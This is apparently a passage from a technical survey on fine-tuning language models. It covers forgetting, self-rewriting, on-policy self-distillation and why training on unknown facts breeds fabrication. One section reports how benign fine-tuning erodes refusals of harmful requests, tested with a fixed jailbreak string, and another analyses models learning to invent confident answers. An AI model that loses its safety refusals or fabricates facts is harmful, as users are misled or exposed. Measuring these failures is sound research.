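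*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) separates style into two parts: the form of the language, and how surprising the content is as a response to the instruction. It compares fine-tuning on human answers, on a chat model's rewrites of them, and on answers the same chat model wrote without seeing them. When the chat model was GPT-3.5, a Llama model fine-tuned on general questions won 1.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 after training on the human answers, 3.6% after training on the rewrites and 5.7% after training on GPT-3.5's own answers. A coding model solved 26.6%, 29.8% and 31.0% of problems at the first attempt, in the same order. Rewriting therefore gave part of the benefit of model-written text, and a larger part in coding than in general questions.

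The rewrites in that experiment had far more uniform language than the human answers, but their perplexity varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 1.52 against 1.53. For answers written without a reference, it was 0.64. This fits the Tolvik example, where rewriting makes the phrasing familiar but not the town. The similar spread in perplexity is partly due to filtering, however, because Li and colleagues removed rewrites whose perplexity differed much from the original's. They also started from base models and measured the quality of the result, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about forgetting.

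### Results on Llama-2-chat

Yang and colleagues measured forgetting by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat with a small LoRA adapter, on either the original answers or the model's own rewrites of them, and testing it on tool use, maths (GSM8K) and coding (HumanEval).

| Trained on | Answers | Tool use | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 19.6% | 29.4% | 13.4% |
| Tool use | original | 34.8% | 21.5% | 9.8% |
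| Tool use | rewritten | 36.6% | 29.1% | 15.2% |
| Maths | original | 17.9% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Maths | rewritten | 17.9% | 34.4% | 14.6% |
| Coding | original | 3.6% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Coding | rewritten | 8.0% | 24.9% | 18.3% |

When the model was trained on tool use, rewriting prevented nearly all the loss in maths and left coding slightly above where it started. The coding differences are small in absolute terms. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model solved 22 (13.4%) before training, 16 (9.8%) after training on the original demonstrations and 25 (15.2%) after training on the rewritten ones. Rewriting helped much less when the model was trained on code. Tool use still fell from 19.6% to 8.0%, and rewriting prevented only 1.7 points of the 6.2-point loss in maths.

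The effect was also smaller on a newer model. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on tool use, its maths score fell from 81.6% to 77.8% with the originals and to 79.5% with the rewrites. Its coding score fell from 59.8% to 54.3% with the originals and to 56.1% with the rewrites. Rewriting therefore prevented 44% of the loss in maths and a third of the loss in coding.

### Safety training and helpfulness

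Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data is harmless. Llama-2-chat gave safe responses to 99.8% of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 82.1% after training on the original maths solutions, and 87.1% after training on the rewrites.

A harder test adds a jailbreak, here a fixed string of text that tends to make models comply with harmful requests. The next table gives the share of safe responses under this attack and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older model, text-davinci-003. Before fine-tuning, 88.9% of responses under attack were safe and the win rate was 66.0%.

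| Trained on | Safe under jailbreak: original answers | Safe under jailbreak: rewrites | Win rate: original answers | Win rate: rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 87.3% | 94.4% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Maths | 54.8% | 65.6% | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| Coding | 83.7% | 88.7% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Alpaca | 52.7% | 86.2% | 27.6% | 65.1% |
| Dolly | 26.5% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 57.5% |
| LIMA | 58.1% | 78.1% | 41.3% | 59.4% |
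| OpenHermes | 61.5% | 87.5% | 65.3% | 72.9% |

The last four datasets are general collections of instructions and answers. Dolly, which has human-written answers, shows the largest difference under attack, 26.5% against 72.7%. (The figures here all come from the standard rewriting prompt, while the Dolly row in Yang and colleagues' main table mixes results from two prompts.) Rewriting preserved more of the safety training on every dataset, but the loss after fine-tuning on maths or Dolly was still considerable.

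The scoring method probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat. Yang and colleagues counted safe responses by matching keywords from stock refusals. A model that keeps its original phrasing will keep using those keywords, but one that has learned to refuse in a different style may be scored as unsafe. They tested only one set of harmful requests and fixed attack strings, and acknowledge that other jailbreaks might give different results.

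The win rates need even more caution. After maths training, rewriting changed the AlpacaEval win rate by 43 points, but changed the same models' scores for tool use, maths and coding by less than 3 points. Differences in length and style probably account for much of the larger gap. In Yang and colleagues' published tool-use example, the original answer is a single function call, and the rewrite adds a paragraph explaining it. Training on bare function calls teaches a model to stop early, while training on the rewrites lets it keep explaining its answers. Judges such as GPT-4 tend to prefer longer answers, and Yang and colleagues used the plain win rate, which doesn't correct for this.

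The other rows support the same conclusion. OpenHermes consists mostly of text from GPT-4, and training on its original answers barely changed the win rate. Alpaca's original answers also came from a model, text-davinci-003, but training on them cut the win rate to 27.6%. AlpacaEval compares answers with those of text-davinci-003. A perfect imitation of that model would win about half the time, so imitation explains only part of the drop. Model-written training answers are evidently not enough to keep an assistant's answers helpful.

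Chen and colleagues report a more extreme case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's AlpacaEval win rate, this time against GPT-4, fell from 41.6% to 0.0% with SFT, while reinforcement learning left it at 42.0%. After SFT, the model had probably begun answering ordinary prompts the way it answered the puzzle, though it may also have lost some ability. Restoring an assistant's normal way of answering helps users, but it isn't evidence that rewriting preserved an equal amount of knowledge or skill.

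### Dose and knowledge tests

Yang and colleagues also varied the proportion of rewrites in the training data, from none to all. As the proportion rose, the model did better on two maths tests, refused more harmful requests and won more comparisons on AlpacaEval. Its weights changed less, and its outputs stayed closer to the original model's. Training on more examples had the opposite effect on all of these measures.

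This supports a link between rewriting and forgetting, but it doesn't show which property of the rewrites is responsible, because length, wording and added explanation all change together. One measurement is also partly circular. Yang and colleagues measured how far the model's outputs had shifted by comparing its responses to harmful requests before and after training. The original model refused nearly all of these requests, so any loss of safety training automatically counts as a shift in outputs.

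Neither ordinary SFT nor training on rewritten demonstrations changed scores much on five tests of knowledge and common sense, including TruthfulQA. After tool-use training, the scores stayed within a point of the original model's. Ordinary SFT did so little damage on these tests that there was little loss for rewriting to prevent.

Later work found some forgetting in newer models. When Zhu and colleagues trained four of them on tool use with SFT, the models' TruthfulQA scores fell by 6.5, 4.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by at most 2.4 points, but scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, fell by 8 to 13 points.

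The test format may explain part of this. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU only require a model to pick an option, so they can miss damage to how it writes or reasons at length. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, models trained on another model's chat answers mostly kept their MMLU and IFEval scores, but some became much worse at hard maths problems that need long chains of reasoning. Small changes on knowledge tests are therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten little. They also don't show whether it has lost particular facts, which is a separate problem with training on facts the model didn't know.

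### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. The SFT answers in maths and science came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, not people.

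A method can always forget less by learning less, so the comparison is between models with similar accuracy on the new task, drawn from dozens trained with different settings. GRPO left the average on six general tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered it, most sharply after maths training. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off under SFT between learning the new task and keeping general ability.

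Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation over many more runs using a small image classifier. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it only on digits. The digit task was to tell even from odd, so for a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as a correct label, much as many wordings can express the same fact. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

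The KL divergence from the original network to the fine-tuned one, measured on digits alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same curve related KL divergence to forgetting for both SFT and reinforcement learning. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, so the smaller weight changes Yang and colleagues observed are weaker evidence for rewriting than they might seem. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

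The classifier also allowed a test that is especially relevant to rewriting. Suppose the network looks at a 4 and gives the labels 0, 2 and 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with the other 0.4 on odd digits. One fully correct way to train it is to label every even digit 0. Another is to keep its own preferences among the correct labels and remove only the errors, which gives 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. The distance from the network to each target is:

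KL(always 0 ‖ network) = log(1 / 0.1) = 2.30 nats

KL(own preferences ‖ network) = log(1 / 0.6) = 0.51 nats

SFT on labels of the second kind, which Shenfeld and colleagues call the oracle, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This result is the best theoretical support for self-rewriting, because it shows that SFT on fixed targets can preserve old abilities if the targets are close enough to what the model would have produced. But a rewrite only approximates such a target, because the model still has to change to say "Røros".

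Shenfeld and colleagues then asked why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. Unlike SFT, it trains on text written by the current model, and it can make wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, they compared four methods on science questions.

| Who writes the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Learns from wrong answers too |
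|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Another source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. Keeping the text on-policy therefore reduced KL divergence and forgetting, whether or not the model learned from wrong answers.

### When a model's own text still causes forgetting

If closeness to the original model were all that mattered, training on text sampled from that model should cause almost no forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Self-SFT, in which the initial model writes five answers to each prompt and is then trained on all the correct ones for two passes through the data. Their ordinary SFT used answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, with gains shown as negative numbers.

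| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT caused less forgetting than SFT in three cases and more in the other three. It always caused more forgetting than GRPO. KL divergence predicted forgetting less well than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For example, training Llama on general knowledge with Self-SFT led to a smaller KL divergence than with SFT (39 nats against 48) but more forgetting.

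Training a model on its own text can change it, partly because of sampling error. The model names Bergen as Tolvik's birthplace 30 times in 100. If it trained on very many of its own answers, the pushes toward and away from Bergen would cancel out. If the dataset has only one answer, Bergen, the first step pushes Bergen up by 0.70 and everything else down. Each further pass over that answer moves the model closer to certainty, even though the text was on-policy when the model wrote it. Filtering for correct answers adds another push, because the dataset no longer matches how often the model gives each answer.

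Thinking Machines found the same problem in Qwen3-32B, whose IFEval score fell when they trained it on its own outputs. They attribute the drop to noise in the first training steps and then to the model's continuing drift away from a fixed dataset. Refreshing the text addresses this drift. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data matched SFT's accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself.

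A model's own text can still help prevent forgetting when it covers the abilities at risk. Thinking Machines wanted to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of company documents without losing its skills as an assistant, so they added general chat prompts to the training data, with answers Qwen3-8B had written before the training. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved those skills less well, even though it is the more capable model.

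### Reconciling the results

Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text the model wrote itself reduced forgetting considerably, but Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting with such text. Both results can be right, for several reasons.

Yang and colleagues compared rewrites with the original answers, while Chen and colleagues mainly studied the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. Rewriting could improve greatly on human text and still fall well short of GRPO. The two studies also compared self-written text with different alternatives. Dolly's human answers are probably far from Llama-2-chat's usual style, whereas Chen and colleagues' SFT answers came from another chat model, so using self-written text removed less unfamiliar wording.

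The amount of training also differed. For Dolly, Yang and colleagues trained a small adapter on 2,000 answers for two passes. Chen and colleagues also trained for two passes, but on 10,000 to 13,000 prompts with up to five answers each, and they used a high learning rate for the small models in the table. They found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task. More training gives the model more time to drift from a fixed set of rewrites, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments, forgetting increased with dataset size.

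A larger test of self-rewriting, by Wang and colleagues on 50,000 maths problems, gave a result between these two. SFT on the original solutions cut general accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and self-rewriting prevented between a quarter and two-fifths of that loss. Some of the remaining loss may come from the original solutions, which stayed in the dataset whenever a rewrite failed the answer check. *RAFT* (2026), which builds on self-rewriting, also filters out rewrites that drift from the original meaning. Stricter checks like this could increase forgetting if rejected rewrites are replaced with the original answers.

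Training on fully on-policy text doesn't always prevent forgetting either. Zhu and colleagues used on-policy self-distillation to train four models on tool use. All four kept their TruthfulQA scores, but their IFEval scores fell by 12, 8, 0.4 and 24 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost only 0.4 points, also got worse at tool use, falling from 52.6% to 35.1%.

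## How much of the demonstration the model still learns

Wang and colleagues found that self-rewriting reduced forgetting, but the models improved at maths only about a third to a half as much as they did with the original solutions. Rewriting a demonstration can remove part of what it was meant to teach.

### Losing the hard step

Suppose a demonstration asks for the smallest value of x + 9/x when x is positive. The person's solution has two steps:

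1. The average of two positive numbers is never below the square root of their product, so x + 9/x is at least 2√9 = 6.
2. The sum equals 6 when x = 3, so 6 is the minimum and not just a lower bound.

A model that hasn't learned why step 2 matters might write only "x + 9/x is at least 6, so the minimum is 6." Or it might use a familiar method, such as trying whole numbers, which gives 10, 6.5, 6 and 6.25 for x = 1 to 4. Both rewrites pass the final-answer check because they end in the right answer. But the first teaches the model to answer 6 even when the problem restricts x to 4 or more, where the minimum is 6.25. Trying whole numbers fails on x + 8/x, giving 5.67 when the true minimum is 2√8, or about 5.66.

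In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) measured how well models use a solution they could not find themselves. They gave Qwen3 models worked solutions to maths problems that each model had failed in all 12 attempts. The models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters then succeeded in 41%, 64% and 59% of new attempts, compared with at most 3% without the solution. A third of the audited successes closely reproduced the supplied text, and fewer than half gave a derivation that stood on its own. The sets were small (111, 44 and 35 problems), but the results suggest that rewrites of hard solutions often fail or rely heavily on the original. A rewrite that copies the original keeps the hard step, but also the unfamiliar wording that rewriting is supposed to remove.

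The models also flagged only 13% to 26% of partial answers that contained an error, even with the correct solution in the prompt. This matters for on-policy self-distillation because the teacher has to guide a student's flawed attempt.

### New skills and new facts

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can learn from demonstrations while staying close to its own style. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, using either SFT or on-policy self-distillation. The table gives percentage accuracy, generally averaged over three training runs. Before training, the model averaged 65.5% on six general tests.

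| New task | Before | SFT | Self-distillation | General tests after SFT | General tests after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation beat SFT by 4 to 7 points on the new tasks and lost at most one point on the general tests. When the team trained one model on the three tasks in turn, the model kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT its performance on each task fell once training moved to the next.

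Self-distillation's advantage over SFT grew with model size. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning from an example in the prompt. That is plausible, since a teacher model that can't follow the demonstration can't teach much from it, but they tested only one model family on one task.

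The researchers also trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical demonstrations that contained no written-out reasoning. SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by 29%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened answers by only 9%. However, self-distillation's tendency to preserve a model's existing behaviour can also be a drawback. The researchers found it difficult to turn a model that didn't write out its reasoning into one that did.

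The test of new facts used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from the articles. Before training, the model answered none of the test questions correctly. Afterwards, it got every detail right on 80% of them with SFT and 89% with self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 80% with SFT and 98% with self-distillation.

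This comparison favours self-distillation, because its teacher was given the article as well as the answer, while SFT trained only on the questions and answers. Self-distillation scored 75% with the article alone, and lower still with the answer alone. So given the same information, the model learned more facts from SFT. A typical demonstration, like the Tolvik biography, comes without a source article, so the answer-only result is more relevant.

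### Training without the reference answer

A student can beat the original model without having learned from the reference answer, so a better test is to repeat the training without the reference. An otherwise identical teacher and student would then agree perfectly and training would change nothing, so these experiments give the teacher another advantage. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The student answers with thinking off, and the teacher scores that answer with thinking on.

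Zhang, Chow and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026). They varied what the teacher saw and, after 100 training steps, measured the student's gain on 384 new maths problems with thinking on.

| Shown to the teacher | Training runs | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 3 | 1.80 (0.20 to 3.47) |
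| Another problem's answer | 3 | 1.67 (0.07 to 3.32) |
| The correct answer only | 4 | 2.41 (0.86 to 3.99) |
| A polished solution | 3 | 3.10 (1.54 to 4.73) |
| The full reasoning | 4 | 2.38 (0.91 to 3.86) |

More than half of the largest gain occurred without any reference. The polished solution added 1.30 points (0.20 to 2.41), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference.

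The content of the reference still made some difference. In two further comparisons, with one run each, Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct solution with a text of similar length about another problem. Accuracy fell by 1.95 points (0.20 to 3.78) and 2.15 points (0.39 to 3.97). A whole irrelevant solution may affect the teacher's output more than a short wrong answer does.

SmolLM3-3B, from a different model family, benefited more clearly. After 50 steps, showing the teacher the full reasoning added 2.0 points over showing it nothing. By step 100, every version had fallen below the original model, but the one with the full reasoning had fallen least. A result outside the Qwen family is especially useful because even a random training signal can raise Qwen's scores, as Robert and Qader (2026) point out in *One Symptom, Three Levers*.

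*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from the correct solution on Qwen3-8B. The table shows average accuracy (%) on three maths competitions, over four runs for each trained model.

| Training | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Teacher sees the correct solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Teacher sees another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |
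| Teacher sees no solution | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| SFT | 63.0 | 50.0 |

When the teacher ran with thinking off, students tested with thinking off scored between 19.1% and 20.4%, regardless of what the teacher was shown. The students seem to have learned to write out long reasoning even with thinking off. In some runs, up to 70% of their answers contained a stray end-of-thinking marker.

*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) reports a less clear pattern, based on one training run of each version. With a thinking teacher, the correct solution gave no consistent advantage at 8 billion parameters but improved results on all three maths competitions at 4 billion. After science training at 1.7 billion, students did better on all three science tests without the correct solution.

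Shrestha and Tessier's most surprising result came from a teacher with thinking off. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average in maths from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher was given the correct solution, and to 67.6% when it was given a solution to another problem. Adhinarta and colleagues found almost no gain with such a teacher, so the effect may depend on details of the setup, such as the strong repetition penalty Shrestha and Tessier applied when testing these students.

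This objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues' results, because Qwen2.5 has no thinking mode to transfer. But their teacher's prompt asks for "the thinking process", and that instruction could help by itself. They report no run in which the prompt kept the instruction but included a demonstration for a different question.

### Problems the model has not practised

Adhinarta and colleagues also examined self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher receives one of the student's successful answers and, for coding, any error messages. Earlier work reported that SDPO beat GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, at programming, but it trained and tested on the same problems, changing only some of the checks each program had to pass. Adhinarta and colleagues held out half the problems and trained each model four times with each method. The table shows the change in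 accuracy, in points.

| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new checks | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The models had learned to solve the practice problems without getting better at programming. Science training had a similar but milder result. SDPO and GRPO models did about equally well on average on new questions in the subject they had practised. SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects and tool use by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by 1 to 2.

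This is weaker evidence against learning from human demonstrations, because SDPO's reference answers come from the student and contain only methods it could already produce. Shenfeld and colleagues used outside demonstrations, and the gains held up on new questions from the same task.

### Fewer kinds of answer

A model may lose some of its ways of solving a problem even when its average accuracy rises. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested for this by sampling 16 answers to each science question and checking whether any was correct. Extra attempts help a model much more when it varies its approach than when it repeats itself. The results are percentages averaged over four subjects and three training runs.

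| Model | Method | Accuracy of one answer | Any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation did as well or better with one answer but worse with 16. Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain this by deriving the distribution that self-distillation aims for. In its simplest form, with no added penalty for moving away from the original model, it is

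new probability ∝ original probability × e^(average score)

score = log [ p(answer | prompt, reference answer) / p(answer | prompt) ]

The average is over the reference answers that the teacher might see. Suppose a model correctly solves a geometry problem with algebra 30% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time. If the references are samples of its own correct answers, three-quarters of them use algebra. Suppose also that each reference doubles the probability of its own approach and leaves the other unchanged. The average scores are then 0.75 × ln 2 = 0.52 for algebra and 0.25 × ln 2 = 0.17 for the diagram. The odds in favour of algebra rise from 3 to 1 to 3 × e^0.35, or about 4.2 to 1. A reward for correctness alone would multiply both probabilities by the same factor and leave the odds at 3 to 1.

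In a task about finding paths through a graph, the team gave the teacher correct solutions from other models as references, with different amounts of variety. The students' own solutions remained uniform even when the references were more varied.

Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that their method still outperformed the original model and SFT with up to 128 attempts per question. The two findings are compatible because they did not compare their method with reinforcement learning. A self-distilled model can solve more problems than it did before training and still produce less varied output than a model trained with GRPO.

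### Swapping one correct solution for another

A reference answer also contains one person's choice of method, notation and order of steps. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, tested how much these choices affect the teacher. For each of 500 maths problems, they kept the student's answer fixed and varied which of two correct solutions the teacher, Qwen3-8B, saw. This could change the teacher's predictions substantially. In one example, only one token was among the teacher's five most likely next tokens with both solutions.

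Monte Carlo Privileged Distillation (MCPD) is meant to make the teacher less sensitive to the choice of solution. It hides a random part of the solution from the teacher, usually 30% of the tokens in the maths experiments. It does this four times and averages the teacher's four distributions, so predictions that depend on one particular phrase or step count for less. MCPD reduced the teacher's sensitivity on 80.4% of the problems.

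Across four models, average accuracy on three maths competitions was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than with the full solution. These gains are small, since each test has 30 problems and one problem is worth more than 3 points, although averaging 12 attempts per problem removes some of the noise. The change in the teacher's predictions is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a student trained using one reference solution per problem partly learns the approach of that solution's author. Self-rewriting probably has the same weakness.

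### New ability or easier access

Much of the gain in maths seems to come from making existing abilities easier to use. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that Qwen had failed in four attempts with thinking off but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. Qiu and Agarwal trained their models for 16 passes over problems that the models had failed 16 times with thinking off. Afterwards, the models solved these problems in only 3% to 7% of attempts with thinking off, but in 62% to 78% with it on. The models had always been able to solve some of the problems, and training hardly carried that ability over to answers given with thinking off. However, the problem sets were so small that 16 passes came to at most about 30 updates.

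Turning thinking on for both teacher and student tests the solution's value more cleanly, because without the solution the student would initially have nothing to learn from the teacher. In that setting, ordinary on-policy self-distillation lowered the scores of Qiu and Agarwal's models by 1.9 to 3.6 points. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also reports lower maths scores across several model families. But a variant called Purified OPSD, which gives less weight to signals that depend only on the solution's text, raised the scores of Qiu and Agarwal's models by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Worked solutions can therefore help in maths, but the benefit is small and easy to lose.

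New facts are a much clearer case, because a model can't work them out by thinking for longer. If it reliably answers "Røros" after training, it must have learned that from the demonstration.

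## Why training on unknown facts leads to fabrication

A model can correctly learn Tolvik's birthplace from a demonstration, but the same training can make its answers about other people worse. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The behavioural account is that the model learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts, so it fabricates them. According to the interference account, storing new facts disturbs similar ones the model already had, and some of those are lost.

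### The behavioural account

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, gave an early version of the behavioural account. Behaviour cloning is another name for training on demonstrations. The person who writes a demonstration may know things that the model doesn't, and the model sees only the answer, not the knowledge behind it. The best imitation is to guess what the person knew and then write what someone with that knowledge would write. As Gao puts it, the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". In symbols:

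p(answer) = sum over possible hidden facts h of p(h) × p(answer | h)

Sampling from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing a fact at random from the model's beliefs and then answering as if the model had observed that fact.

Suppose every biography in a dataset gives a birthplace, and a user asks about a botanist whose birthplace the model hasn't learned. The model assigns each of ten cities a probability of 0.1. A person who knew the answer would always name the right city, so the formula gives each city a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. It gives "I do not know" a probability of zero, because no biography in the dataset contains that phrase.

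The SFT loss pushes the model to exactly this distribution. If the true birthplace is equally likely to be any of the ten cities, the expected loss is the average of −log p(city), which is lowest when each city has probability 0.1:

log 10 = 2.30 nats

If the model kept half its probability for "I do not know", each city would have a probability of 0.05 and the expected loss would rise to log 20, or 3.00. Training therefore removes this honest answer, and the loss-minimising model names a city every time and is wrong nine times in ten.

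Its token probabilities are still calibrated, since it gives each city 0.1 and each is right one time in ten. But a reader who sees only "She was born in Bergen" can't tell that the model gave Bergen a probability of 0.1. If the reader takes the sentence as fully confident, the overconfidence gap is 0.9. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a related theorem by Kalai and Vempala that sets a lower bound on how often a calibrated language model must hallucinate about certain classes of facts.

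John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a talk at Berkeley in 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a model as containing something like a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. One of his examples was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to look up the fact if it is already in the graph, and to make things up if it isn't. Whether a demonstration is harmful therefore depends on which facts the model already has, and the people who write demonstrations usually can't tell. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model trains on a larger model's answers.

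Goldberg (2023) expanded on this argument in an essay, pointing out that a model trained on an unknown answer might memorise it, which he considered harmless but not very useful. He worried that the model would instead generalise and learn to invent answers. Later experiments on lost facts suggest that memorising is not harmless either.

### What happens after the guess

A guess can also affect the rest of the answer. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but unable to see where the prize is, opens each box half the time. Because the box the expert opened always contained the prize, the model then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true probability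 is one half.

The model has mistaken its own guess for evidence. In the ten-city example, the two ways of reasoning are:

If an expert wrote "Bergen": P(born in Bergen | expert wrote "Bergen") = 1

If the model guessed "Bergen": P(born in Bergen | model guessed "Bergen") = 0.1

Ortega and colleagues call the second calculation an intervention, because the model's own choice is not evidence about the world. But a language model receives its own words and other people's words alike as tokens in a sequence. After writing "She was born in Bergen", it may describe her childhood there as confidently as if it had read her birthplace in a reliable source.

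Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which a model imitated an expert who usually chose the best one. When the model treated its own earlier choices as the expert's, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

One remedy is to let the model act and then train it towards what an expert would have done next. On-policy self-distillation has a similar structure, with the informed teacher as the expert. This can correct what the model infers from a guess, but it doesn't prevent the guess. A model that can't see which box holds the prize still has to open one, and an expert who knows where the prize is never demonstrates declining to choose.

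### What this predicts for rewriting

The ten-city derivation holds however the answer is phrased, as long as it names a city. A faithful paraphrase still names one, so the best distribution over birthplaces stays the same and gives "I do not know" no probability.

The behavioural account therefore predicts that faithful rewording alone won't reduce fabrication. In self-rewriting, the model that writes the new answer has the reference answer in its prompt, so it too is a demonstrator with hidden information. The account would predict less fabrication only if the rewrite hedged the birthplace or left it out.

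### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To test whether new facts cause errors, researchers need to know which facts are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, developed a method for this called SliCK. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question using ten prompts, each with four example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded one greedy answer, generated by taking the most likely token at every step, and 16 random samples. They used the resulting 170 answers per fact to sort the facts as follows.

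| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

Tolvik's birthplace would almost certainly count as Unknown, even though the model outputs Røros once in 100 answers. SliCK samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the birthplace is a single token, this reduces the probability of Røros from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000, so the chance of it appearing at least once in 160 samples is about 4%.

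The categories remained largely accurate after fine-tuning. Models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so they had known few of those facts before fine-tuning.

### Unknown facts are slow to learn and costly once learned

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on short factual questions, varying the share of unknown facts while keeping the dataset size fixed. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the dataset, the unknown examples had clearly lowered its accuracy.

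A simple formula describes most of the variation in accuracy, with an R² of 0.86:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

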